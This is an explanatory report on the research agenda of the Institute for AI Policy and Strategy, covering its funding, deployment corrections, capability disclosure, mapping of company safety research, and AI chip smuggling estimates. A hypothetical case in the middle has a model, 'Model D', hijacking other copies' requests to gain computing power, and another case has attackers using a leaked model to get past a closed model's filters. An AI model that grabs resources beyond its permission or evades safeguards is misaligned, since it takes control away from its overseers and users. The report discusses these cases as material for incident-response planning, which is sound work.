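# The research agenda of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, from its 2023 launch to 2026

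## The four research areas chosen in 2023

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US think tank that studies how governments and AI companies can reduce the risks of advanced AI. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group, launched it on 26 September 2023. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* gave its mission as reducing risks from the development and deployment of "frontier AI systems". The institute's first agenda had four parts: US regulation of AI, compute governance, international governance with a focus on China, and "lab governance", its name at the time for safety measures that the leading AI companies could adopt.

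Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 the usual examples were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. As the technology advances, a rule for "frontier" models covers different systems from one year to the next. IAPS's founders worried mainly about catastrophic risks, meaning accidents or misuse on a very large scale, and they expected the most capable models to pose most of that risk.

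Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means influencing AI development by regulating or monitoring access to compute. In a job advertisement from spring 2023, Rethink Priorities described it as governing access to "significant, concentrated computing resources", and suggested that it could be a uniquely feasible way to guarantee that developers build and deploy all of the most powerful systems safely. The case for it is that a government can count and restrict chips far more easily than it can restrict code or ideas, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and very few firms can make the best ones.

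Export controls, the US rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods abroad, were the main form of compute governance already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls, issued rules on 7 October 2022 that restricted sales to China. They required a licence for chips above set levels of both processing speed and data transfer between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training large models, exceeded both levels. The rules also restricted the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Nobody knew in early 2023 how well the rules would work, and this became one of the future institute's first research questions.

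### From a research team to a think tank

IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team. Peter Wildeford co-founded both Rethink Priorities and IAPS, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. The team's earlier work was broad and rather long-range. Its members surveyed specialists on medium-term goals for AI governance, traced how large language models spread from one developer to another, and assessed the accuracy of old expert forecasts of AI progress.

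By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and had recently narrowed its work to four areas. Two people worked on compute, one on China, three on companies and three on US regulation. Most of these groups had started only that spring. The team had also begun to favour short reports and briefings that it could produce quickly, and it kept much of its work private.

Michael Aird, who co-led the team, gave several reasons for the change. Major domestic legislation on AI looked more likely than the team had believed in 2022, so the team needed to consider ordinary regulation as well as national security policy. Governments and the public had become excited and worried about AI faster than expected, which was a reason to work somewhat more on governments and somewhat less on companies. Many chances to influence decisions had opened at once. Events were also moving so fast that a long strategic study would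 be out of date soon after it appeared. Aird concluded that, at least for the coming months, the team should put more of its effort into work that a particular decision-maker could use.

He also wanted a little more advocacy for specific proposals, but still less advocacy than research into which proposals were best. To do this advocacy, the team had to become known outside its existing circle.

These shifts were modest, as Aird acknowledged. He still wanted several people working on company safeguards, and the company group was as large as the regulation group and three times the size of the China group. It also had the busiest schedule, with new recommendations planned every two to four weeks from mid-August. Aird presented the lessons as his personal views and explained them only briefly. He said the team might later reverse some of them, for instance by returning to broader strategic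 questions if fewer policy openings remained.

### What each area set out to do

Public descriptions of the agenda differ slightly. On its podcast feed, IAPS listed AI regulations, compute governance, international governance and China, and lab governance. Rethink Priorities' tax filing for 2023, whose text appears in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile in a database of nonprofits, gives the same four "main workstreams". By May 2024, the launch page, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, listed only three teams, omitting lab governance, but still mentioned "the above four areas" further down. IAPS merged its company and regulation teams in 2024, and whoever updated the page evidently missed the later sentence.

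**US regulation.** This team studied American standards, regulations and legislation for AI. The launch page lists two of its questions: how the government should set up and run an agency to regulate advanced AI, and how regulators could update AI rules quickly while still basing them on good information. The second question is hard because a rule that takes years to write may describe models that nobody uses any more. The team worked mainly by studying how other industries had handled regulation and risk management and asking which lessons applied to AI. A contractor was also building a database of proposals that the US government could adopt in the near or medium term, with notes on the likely effect and feasibility of each.

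In its first months, the team planned mostly to advise contacts in think tanks, technical organisations and government who already had the connections and standing to reach policymakers. It would approach regulators directly once it had built up its own expertise. This order was sensible for a group with three researchers and no record in Washington, but it makes the team's own influence hard to trace.

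The agenda was most specific about **compute governance**. On its launch page, the institute promised to give a young field a firmer "empirical and theoretical grounding". Its immediate task was to find out what the existing export controls had done, and which changes to the rules or their enforcement would be both feasible and useful. Erich Grunewald was examining how far the October 2022 controls would keep large numbers of advanced chips from Chinese developers. That depended on how many such chips China could make and how many it could smuggle in, and the work on smuggling became one of the institute's first reports.

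Onni Aarne worked on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or run on a chip that help enforce or verify rules about its use. One sample question in the spring job advertisement concerned trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program they ran. The question was whether a developer could use them to show how it had trained a model without revealing private data or trade secrets. If so, rival companies or countries could check each other's promises without opening their systems to inspection.

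This work was aimed at US officials and the analysts who advise them. According to the tax filing, senior US policymakers took an interest in the smuggling report and in a forthcoming paper on chip-based mechanisms, which the team was writing with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington. The filing also lists briefings and roundtables that CNAS co-hosted. Rethink Priorities was describing its own work in the filing, so it is better evidence that the team had access to policymakers than that it influenced policy.

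**International governance and China.** In June 2023 this area was a China workstream with one researcher, Oliver Guest. By the launch it had widened to cover international arrangements for governing frontier AI, relations between China and Western countries over AI, and technical and policy developments inside China. Guest was studying the prospects for "track II" diplomacy, in which academics, former officials and others who cannot bind their governments meet to discuss a problem. The method was largely comparative. A report published on 31 October 2023 drew on similar past events and the literature on unofficial diplomacy to advise the organisers of international meetings on AI safety. The area's work was also meant for decision-makers specifically concerned about catastrophic risk, a narrower group than China policy specialists in general.

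The **lab governance** team looked for concrete measures that frontier AI companies could adopt to make a catastrophe less likely. It planned to describe each measure in tiers. A company could adopt a less demanding version at once, then a more demanding version that gave more assurance when AI models crossed some threshold of risk. This would let a company agree to the first step without taking on the burden of the last. However, someone would have to define the thresholds and notice when a model had crossed one, a weakness the plan did not resolve.

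Research topics in mid-2023 included safety culture, the isolation of digital systems, and how to monitor a model after release and shut it down safely. Patrick Levermore was separately assessing a bounty scheme that would pay members of the public for finding safety problems in AI systems. Much of the method came from cybersecurity, where firms have long experience of responding to incidents. AI companies were the first audience, but the tax filing defines the aim as improving safety through "voluntary lab commitments, standards, or regulations". By that definition, the work already overlapped with the regulation team's, so the later merger is unsurprising.

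### A list of priorities

The launch documents called these four subjects "focus areas". IAPS did not publish an argument that they mattered more than other subjects, or that one of the four mattered most. The podcast description lists them in alphabetical order, and the launch announcement covers them briefly, in a passage that lasts one minute and 41 seconds in the narrated version. The launch page mentions "research agendas" behind the longer studies. In June 2023 the team also had a separate working plan for each workstream, which set out its projects, the people the team hoped to reach and how the work might have an effect. The team expected to revise these plans.

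The agenda was also not a survey of open questions in AI policy. Aird's reasons explain why the team moved towards governments and faster work, but not why, for example, compute deserved two researchers and China one. The researchers' existing expertise and the policy openings of 2023 probably settled much of this. That is a defensible way for a small team in a fast-moving field to choose, but it gives outside readers no stated standard for judging whether IAPS chose well, and no stated reason to object when the areas changed.

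### Sponsorship, money and independence

IAPS remained legally part of Rethink Priorities after its launch, although accounts of the launch often call it a spin-off. Rethink Priorities wrote in its summary of 2023 that the institute "evolved out of" its AI governance team. Under the IAPS governance policy, Rethink Priorities is the institute's fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that lends a project its legal status and handles its administration. Rethink Priorities' operations department runs the institute's back office, and the institute answers to Rethink Priorities' board. When a reader noticed that the old team was gone from the staff list, Rethink Priorities replied that its former members were working "under a new banner". It added that it does not pass unrestricted donations on to such projects, so anyone who wants to fund IAPS has to earmark the gift.

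*Benefits and Perks*, a Rethink Priorities staff document from December 2025, still describes Rethink Priorities as the body that "legally supports IAPS". By then the two organisations were preparing to separate fully, partly because their operational needs had diverged.

Most of IAPS's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Spending on IAPS in 2023 was $1.5 million, according to the tax filing. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of nearly twice that, $2,916,898, for salaries and other running costs. A further $828,049 followed in April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records a much larger award in April 2025, of $11,510,081 over two years. Open Philanthropy (2024) also made a $2.1 million grant to Rethink Priorities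 that covered IAPS and several other programmes. All three of the institute's own grants came with the same short description of its work, which lists AI policy and standards, compute governance and international governance, but not company safeguards.

This dependence drew criticism within a month of the launch. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article warned that the network was pushing policymakers towards fears of an AI apocalypse, possibly drawing attention away from other worries and benefiting leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune and described the influence as covert.

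A few days later, Matsakis (2023) named IAPS in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* and traced its funding through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. Citing an unnamed source, she also reported that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS, another Open Philanthropy grantee. Neither think tank answered her request for comment, but the tax filing later confirmed that they were working together.

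Matsakis objected to the outlook IAPS shared with other groups, but gave no instance of a funder altering an IAPS finding. She placed IAPS among groups from one "broad ideological tradition" linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and that had come to treat extreme risks from AI as a leading concern. She argued that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside those groups. The 2023 agenda gives her some support, since none of its four areas treated jobs, discrimination or copyright as a separate subject.

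The institute's published answer is its independence policy, which was in place at the launch, before these articles appeared. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, and none that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence. It relies on nonprofit foundations and individual donors. The ban on corporate money is a real safeguard for a body that advises on rules for AI companies and chipmakers, and outsiders can check it to some extent. The policy does much less to address the complaint about a single philanthropic network, because IAPS itself judges which gifts might compromise it, and the board that oversees it belonged to an organisation whose largest funder in 2023 was also Open Philanthropy.

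## Reports of 2023 and 2024 on company safeguards, regulation and diplomacy

Four days after the institute's launch, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, set out the lab governance team's plan for handling dangers in released models. A deployment correction restricts or withdraws a model in use once a danger appears. They argued that developers need such corrections because testing before release will miss some dangers and because a model can become more dangerous after release. Its developer may update it, or users may make it more capable, for example by connecting it to software that lets it carry out long tasks alone.

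### From partial restrictions to shutdown

Most of the corrections are much less drastic than shutdown. A developer can block particular users, allow only approved users, or limit how many prompts people send in an hour. It can weaken the model, for instance by filtering its outputs or reducing how much text it can take into account at once. It can also ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other tools. The last resort is to take the model off the market, switch off the computers that run it, or destroy the model. A developer can combine these measures and apply them unevenly, for example by letting outside auditors keep abilities that ordinary users lose.

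O'Brien and colleagues organized the measures into a four-stage cycle adapted from a US government guide to handling computer security incidents. In the preparation stage, the developer works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe, sets thresholds for acting, and records who has the authority to act. It also agrees on fallbacks, such as an older model or human operators, with customers who cannot safely lose the service. In the monitoring stage, staff draw on repeated tests, records of the model's inputs and outputs, user reports and the news, and must separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage and tries to fix the cause. During recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, and revises the plans.

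One example of a threshold is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation. If the design had already spread, the company could only stop others from repeating the misuse. The example makes the team's earlier idea of risk thresholds more concrete, but the paper leaves it to companies and standard-setters to set the actual thresholds.

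In the last of the paper's three hypothetical cases, a company moves through much of this range in one night. The company released "Model D", which has internet access, a week earlier. At 1 a.m., about 15% of requests start to produce irrelevant answers, and the share climbs to 30%. A user has asked one copy of the model to develop a universal antiviral drug. That copy has concluded that it needs more computing power, so it intercepts requests meant for other copies, replaces them with pieces of its own problem, and reads the answers.

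When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. Those customers still get stray answers about 15% of the time. The security team notices that the stray answers all concern biology, confirms with some customers that they never asked about it, and concludes by 5 a.m. that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the response plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without them. The team later finds that Model D itself was responsible. The company then withdraws it entirely and holds back its earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

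The case shows the value of deciding in advance who may act, and how much the procedure depends on its trigger. Only about a tenth of the stray answers reach a person who could mark them. If the 3% limit applies to all answers, stray answers alone would have to make up 30% of the total to reach it, even if everyone who saw one marked it. The cases are illustrations, and O'Brien and colleagues report no trial of the procedure at a company.

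The framework works only if the developer controls access to the model. It covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude, which customers reach through the developer's own service. It leaves out open-weight models such as Llama 2, which anyone can download and run, and it cannot help once someone has stolen a copy of a model. Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In another of the cases, attackers use a leaked model to work out how to get past a closed model's filters, and the developer has to withdraw the closed model.

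O'Brien and colleagues therefore advised companies to keep control of access to their models, and suggested that policymakers explore whether they could require this for high-risk models. An appendix links the work to compute governance. Because most large-scale use of any model takes place in big data centres, cloud companies could help detect and stop harmful uses of open models too, though this would miss small-scale use on private machines.

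The commercial obstacles may be just as serious. A company that withdraws a model breaks the products customers have built on it, loses revenue, and may face legal claims if its contracts did not reserve the right to withdraw. Customers may leave for a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that competition would push companies to release models too early and rely on later corrections. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, but few businesses depended on either by then, so these cases are weak evidence that companies would withdraw a model when it was costly. The suggested remedies include clear contract terms, refunds, penalties for companies that fail to act, and an insurance pool, like those of shipowners, to cover part of a company's losses.

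*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), another IAPS paper, treats corrections as one of several layers of defence, for use when testing before release has missed something. This role is sensible because corrections work only if many conditions hold.

### Warning defenders first

A correction restrains one company's model but does little to prepare anyone for the next developer whose model has the same capability. IAPS proposed a way to address that problem in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is an AI ability, such as finding software flaws, that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The paper takes its working definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which named help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control.

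The process begins when a finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The finder may work for the developer, an outside testing group or a government, or may work independently. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to a working group for that type of risk, led by an agency with the relevant expertise. The group brings in other "defenders", such as AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order. The public hears last, to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learn that the ability exists.

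In the first of two worked examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its own security. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair flaws across several sectors. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it. IAPS later developed the idea of giving defenders a head start under the name "differential access".

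The proposal borrows from the way security researchers disclose software flaws. They tell the maker privately and publish once it has had time to issue a fix. A fix removes a software flaw, but restricting one model doesn't eliminate a capability, because others will reach it as training becomes cheaper. Defenders therefore have to protect whatever the capability threatens. The cyber example ends well because the capability that finds vulnerabilities also helps to fix them.

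In the second, harder example, academic testers find that an AI biology tool can design dangerous proteins whose sequences don't resemble those of known pathogens. Firms that make DNA screen orders mainly by checking for such resemblance, so they could unknowingly sell the ingredients of a weapon. Defenders confirm the danger in a military laboratory and may ask the developer to restrict access to the tool while they work on new screening methods and vaccines. But forecasts in the example suggest that a much wider group could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and the new screening methods and vaccines might not be ready by then.

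IAPS described the borrowing as loose. O'Brien and colleagues had noted in 2023 that software makers use disclosure mainly to inform their customers, whereas AI companies may have to discuss fixes with competitors, which might require regulation. IAPS also said early warning can succeed only if, until countermeasures exist, attackers either are unaware of the capability or have no access to a model that has it. If a developer publishes the model itself, secrecy about the capability is the only protection left. Early warning is therefore most useful where a defence exists and people can put it in place quickly, as with many software flaws. Where no defence exists, a warning can still justify limits on who develops or obtains the capability, but that is a different and more contentious policy.

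The IAPS team interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks, and their criticisms changed the scheme's design considerably. Many of them independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which is a problem for a scheme that has to tell companies what to report. The paper also lists reasons people who discover such capabilities don't report them. For example, companies fear leaks of trade secrets, and a tester who extracted nuclear secrets from a model might break secrecy law.

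IAPS asked Congress to create the coordinator, which it estimated would cost about $8 million a year at first, for 100 to 1,000 reports. Biden's order already required companies to report some test results to BIS, the export-control agency, but IAPS doubted that the law behind this requirement could support a complex, permanent system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to IAPS, three of its researchers had also made the case to Congress in a shorter memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

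### What the companies published

Both proposals deal with models that turn out to be dangerous. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined how much three leading companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published on ways to avoid building such models between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that a company had published on its website or whose first author it employed, as long as the work was relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse through the way developers build AI. They checked the websites by hand and searched a large public archive of research papers for certain words in titles. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the research area that fitted it best.

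| Research area | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train models on human judgements | 31 | 39% | No sharp fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% | No sharp fall |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | No sharp fall |
| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | No sharp fall |
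| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing models' pursuit of power | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI: making models report truthfully | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI with stronger grounds for trust | 2 | 3% | Still neglected |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms: simple models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | 1% | Still neglected |
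| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Still neglected |
| Control: preventing harm even from a model that works against its developer | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. To explain the pattern and predict changes, Delaney and colleagues asked whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three counts, since it makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Model organisms do badly because a company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm the public, encourage new rules, and leave evidence that it knew of a danger. Companies have less reason to study harm that several companies' systems cause together, because it is hard to say who is to blame. Safety by design would take years and might at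 first produce less capable systems.

This analysis rests on reasoned judgements, without data on companies' budgets or staff. These judgements are uncertain, as the forecast for control shows. In *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why control was not among the neglected areas, given that it had no papers and few apparent incentives. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to adopt control if outside researchers showed that it worked, because it could let them use models they did not fully trust.

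A count of papers also does not measure quality, and it misses research that companies keep private, which is probably common in robustness because publication can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues corrected their report on 25 September 2024 because faulty code had excluded relevant papers. They also acknowledged that their search had missed work by Google DeepMind on multi-agent safety, so the zero in the table does not mean that there was none.

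Another reader on LessWrong estimated that the data lacked about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. One of the report's authors replied that most of the papers the reader listed had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website, and accepted this as a limitation. He declined to add them because doing so for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent. However, some short research updates from Anthropic were counted because they were labeled as papers on its website. These problems probably don't change the finding that research is concentrated in a few areas, but they make comparisons between the companies unreliable.

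A newer and much larger count by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 came from five companies (the original three plus Meta and Microsoft) and 795 from six American universities. They reused part of the IAPS dataset but defined the subject more widely, so the rise from 80 to 383 does not measure growth. Like IAPS, they found that companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release.

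Their study's results also depend heavily on whether one counts papers or citations. The universities published more safety papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for theirs than any of the universities did.

Strauss and colleagues instead see the main gap in research on what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and only four papers in the whole database covered moderating and filtering outputs. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left out research on models already in use, including deployment corrections, so their map could not have shown this gap. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an outlook that puts existential risk first. Matsakis made a similar complaint about IAPS and its allies in 2023.

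Figures for the whole field give the forecasts some support. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The share on agent foundations, a theoretical subject that the IAPS report placed under safety by design, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. However, the figures are not specific to companies, and a falling share may only mean that other topics grew faster.

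Delaney and colleagues warned that their map could not by itself identify good funding opportunities, because it did not assess which research was promising. Two of them later argued in an article that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps. Supporting that conclusion requires assessing which research is promising, and a lack of company papers is at most a reason to do so.

### Other regulators and international talks

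The regulation team's studies of other industries included a paper on the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. IAPS calls the programme "the linchpin of US biosecurity regulations" in *Our Research*, an index of its publications. The paper drew lessons for AI about licensing, the expertise that regulators need, and the choice between rules that list dangerous items and rules based on an assessment of risk.

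A list is clear and easy to enforce, but it misses a new danger until someone adds it, which is the problem facing the DNA firms in the disclosure example. Rules based on risk adapt better but require regulators who can assess that risk. To find more cases, the team searched all federal agencies for features that an AI regulator might share, such as technical expertise and experience with uncertain phenomena. Such comparisons are good for finding options but are weaker evidence that an option would work for AI, because an inspector can visit a laboratory's freezer, while anyone with a copy of a model can run it where inspectors cannot see it.

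The October 2023 report on safety dialogues described international meetings as a promising way to reduce AI risks. A later brief suggested topics that participants could discuss with little risk of revealing sensitive information. Like those in the domestic disclosure scheme, participants in these dialogues have to share enough to be useful without helping a rival or an attacker.

By 2024 some governments were backing AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. These institutes could take part in such exchanges officially. IAPS published a primer on the "first wave" of them, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and then searched public sources for Chinese organisations that did similar work and had fairly close links to their government. Its list of several possible counterparts could help foreign officials decide whom to approach, although it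 is hard to judge from public sources how much influence an organisation has inside the Chinese government. Before the institutes' international network met in San Francisco in November 2024, IAPS also raised questions about what the network should work on, who should belong and how much central coordination it needed.

### Policy and Standards

By mid-2024, the work of the company and regulation teams overlapped considerably, as the disclosure proposal shows. Four of its seven recommendations were for the US government and three for AI developers, and the government would need the companies' test results to act on any of them. The overlap also appears in a brief that compared Anthropic's voluntary safety policy with British government guidance, and in several submissions that advised US agencies on what to expect of developers.

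During 2024 IAPS combined the two teams' work under the name "Policy and Standards", leaving three research areas instead of four. IAPS's index now lists *Deployment Corrections* and the map of company research under that heading, along with the Select Agent study and the search of federal agencies. The other two headings are compute governance and international governance. A joint paper on who should develop tests for AI models appears under both international governance and Policy and Standards.

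## Controls on AI chips, from the first smuggling estimate to the 2026 cloud rule

The effect of the export controls depends partly on how many restricted chips reach China anyway. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, put the number for 2023 in the hundreds, with a 95% range from 25 to 5,000. Chinese firms had little reason to smuggle while they could legally buy the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's best chips with slower links between chips. Grunewald and Aird expected that to change as the performance gap between these versions and the banned chips grew. They therefore asked how many chips would get through in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state attempted large-scale smuggling and the US government took no new countermeasures.

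Grunewald and Aird worked through two scenarios. In the first, smugglers register many shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, India and Vietnam. Each company orders a small lot of chips from a local Nvidia distributor, relabels them as unrestricted goods and sends them on, probably by air. Grunewald and Aird started from the 21 distributors listed on Nvidia's website for ten likely countries and assumed that number would grow 1.7-fold by 2025. They gave each distributor a 60% chance of selling to smugglers, and assumed three shell companies per distributor, 100 chips a year per company and 2% of chips lost on the way. Their central estimate was 1,500 chips, with a range from 10 to 190,000. The central inputs multiply out to about 6,300, so the simulation evidently weighted low results more heavily than those inputs suggest.

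In the cloud-front scenario, smugglers run about two real cloud companies. Each buys 8,000 chips a year directly from Nvidia or a server maker, keeps a fifth of them in a working data centre to satisfy customers and inspectors, and ships the rest to China. The estimate for this scenario is 14,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 900 to 210,000. Because the companies buy in bulk, smuggling would add about 3% to the cost of a chip, compared with 25% using shell companies.

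Grunewald and Aird's overall estimate was 5,500 smuggled chips in 2025 (150 to 200,000), with about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. They lowered it partly because of a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks. The ranges are so wide because most of the important inputs, apart from the number of distributors, were educated guesses.

They were confident in two of their six recommendations. BIS should keep a registry of who holds controlled chips outside the United States, and Congress should raise the agency's budget by around $50 million. Anyone exporting or reselling chips would report the serial numbers, the buyer and the building where the chips would go to the registry, and inspectors could then check random samples. They said the other four needed more study: stricter customer checks by exporters, licences for sales to key third countries, an interagency programme on the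 supply chain, and checks on end users in South-East Asia. They expected all six together to cut the chance of more than 25,000 smuggled chips from one in five to one in twenty or less.

### Later counts of smuggled chips

The United States tightened its controls later that month and ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. A follow-up from CNAS (2023) repeated the low estimate for that year but warned of larger smuggling operations to come, and journalists found such operations in 2024.

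Grunewald then co-wrote CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model used the same two routes as in 2023, but drew on reported cases where possible. In one case, a broker handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The authors also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

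Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts each chip by its computing power. About half came from a single case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI reduced that count to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each handled and added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market.

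The blended estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 466,000 individual chips, by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese side of the calculation relied heavily on the CNAS model, so the broad agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives a figure of "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming a source. Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 is the best match, because it also counts chips over those two years. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but his chip count was 378,000.

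| Estimate | Year | Central number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2023 | Hundreds | 25–5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird, if smugglers made a large-scale attempt | 2025 | 5,500 | 150–200,000 |
| CNAS, range as given by Epoch AI | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

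Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is about 50 times the 2023 forecast and above the top of the forecast's range. Grunewald and Aird were right that smuggling would grow but badly underestimated how much. Much of the error probably came from the size of orders. They assumed that a typical shell company would buy 100 chips a year, whereas Epoch AI, following CNAS, used a range of 204 to 12,000 for each Chinese seller. The 2023 scenarios also assumed support from the Chinese state, but most of the later evidence concerns commercial brokers, who evidently didn't need it.

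The later estimates differ mainly because they assume different mixes of chips and different detection rates. Epoch AI included more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips than Zakaria did, which raises its estimate of computing power more than its chip count. Its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and the implied total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

Trade records and customs seizures also provide evidence of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and considered its total almost certainly too low. In October 2026 Malaysian customs announced the seizure of 30 AI servers declared as electrical components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If each server held eight chips, as is common, the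 shipment contained 240 chips, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

### Checking where a chip is

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, the on-chip features for enforcing rules, could help show whether a chip is at its registered location. IAPS's Onni Aarne made the general case for them in *Secure, Governable Chips*, written with two CNAS researchers and published in January 2024. The paper proposed a secure module on each AI chip to check that the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a valid operating licence. A smuggled chip could then stop working when its licence ran out. Leading chips already had much of the necessary technology, but it needed strengthening against owners with the money and time to attack it.

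Location verification, a more modest mechanism, limits how far a chip can be from a trusted server by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a tighter estimate of roughly 1,000 km. The larger figure is the safer limit, since a smuggler might use a radio link faster than fibre.

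A chip's owner can add delay to its reply but can't remove it, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule out China. Real networks route data indirectly, so a chip may fail a test that strict even if it is where its owner says it is, and a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

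IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that developers could soon add a location check through software alone, at fairly low cost. According to IAPS, the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. The 2025 CNAS paper proposed that BIS make periodic proof of location a condition of export licences.

The objections concern tampering, privacy and cost:

- **Tampering.** Someone who extracts a chip's key can leave a small device in Singapore to answer for a chip in China. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. That would raise an alarm but wouldn't reveal where the chip went.
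- **Privacy.** Customers may not want an American company or agency tracking their equipment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, replies that timing signals can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. The timing itself reveals only a rough distance, but a registry linking chips to owners would reveal more.
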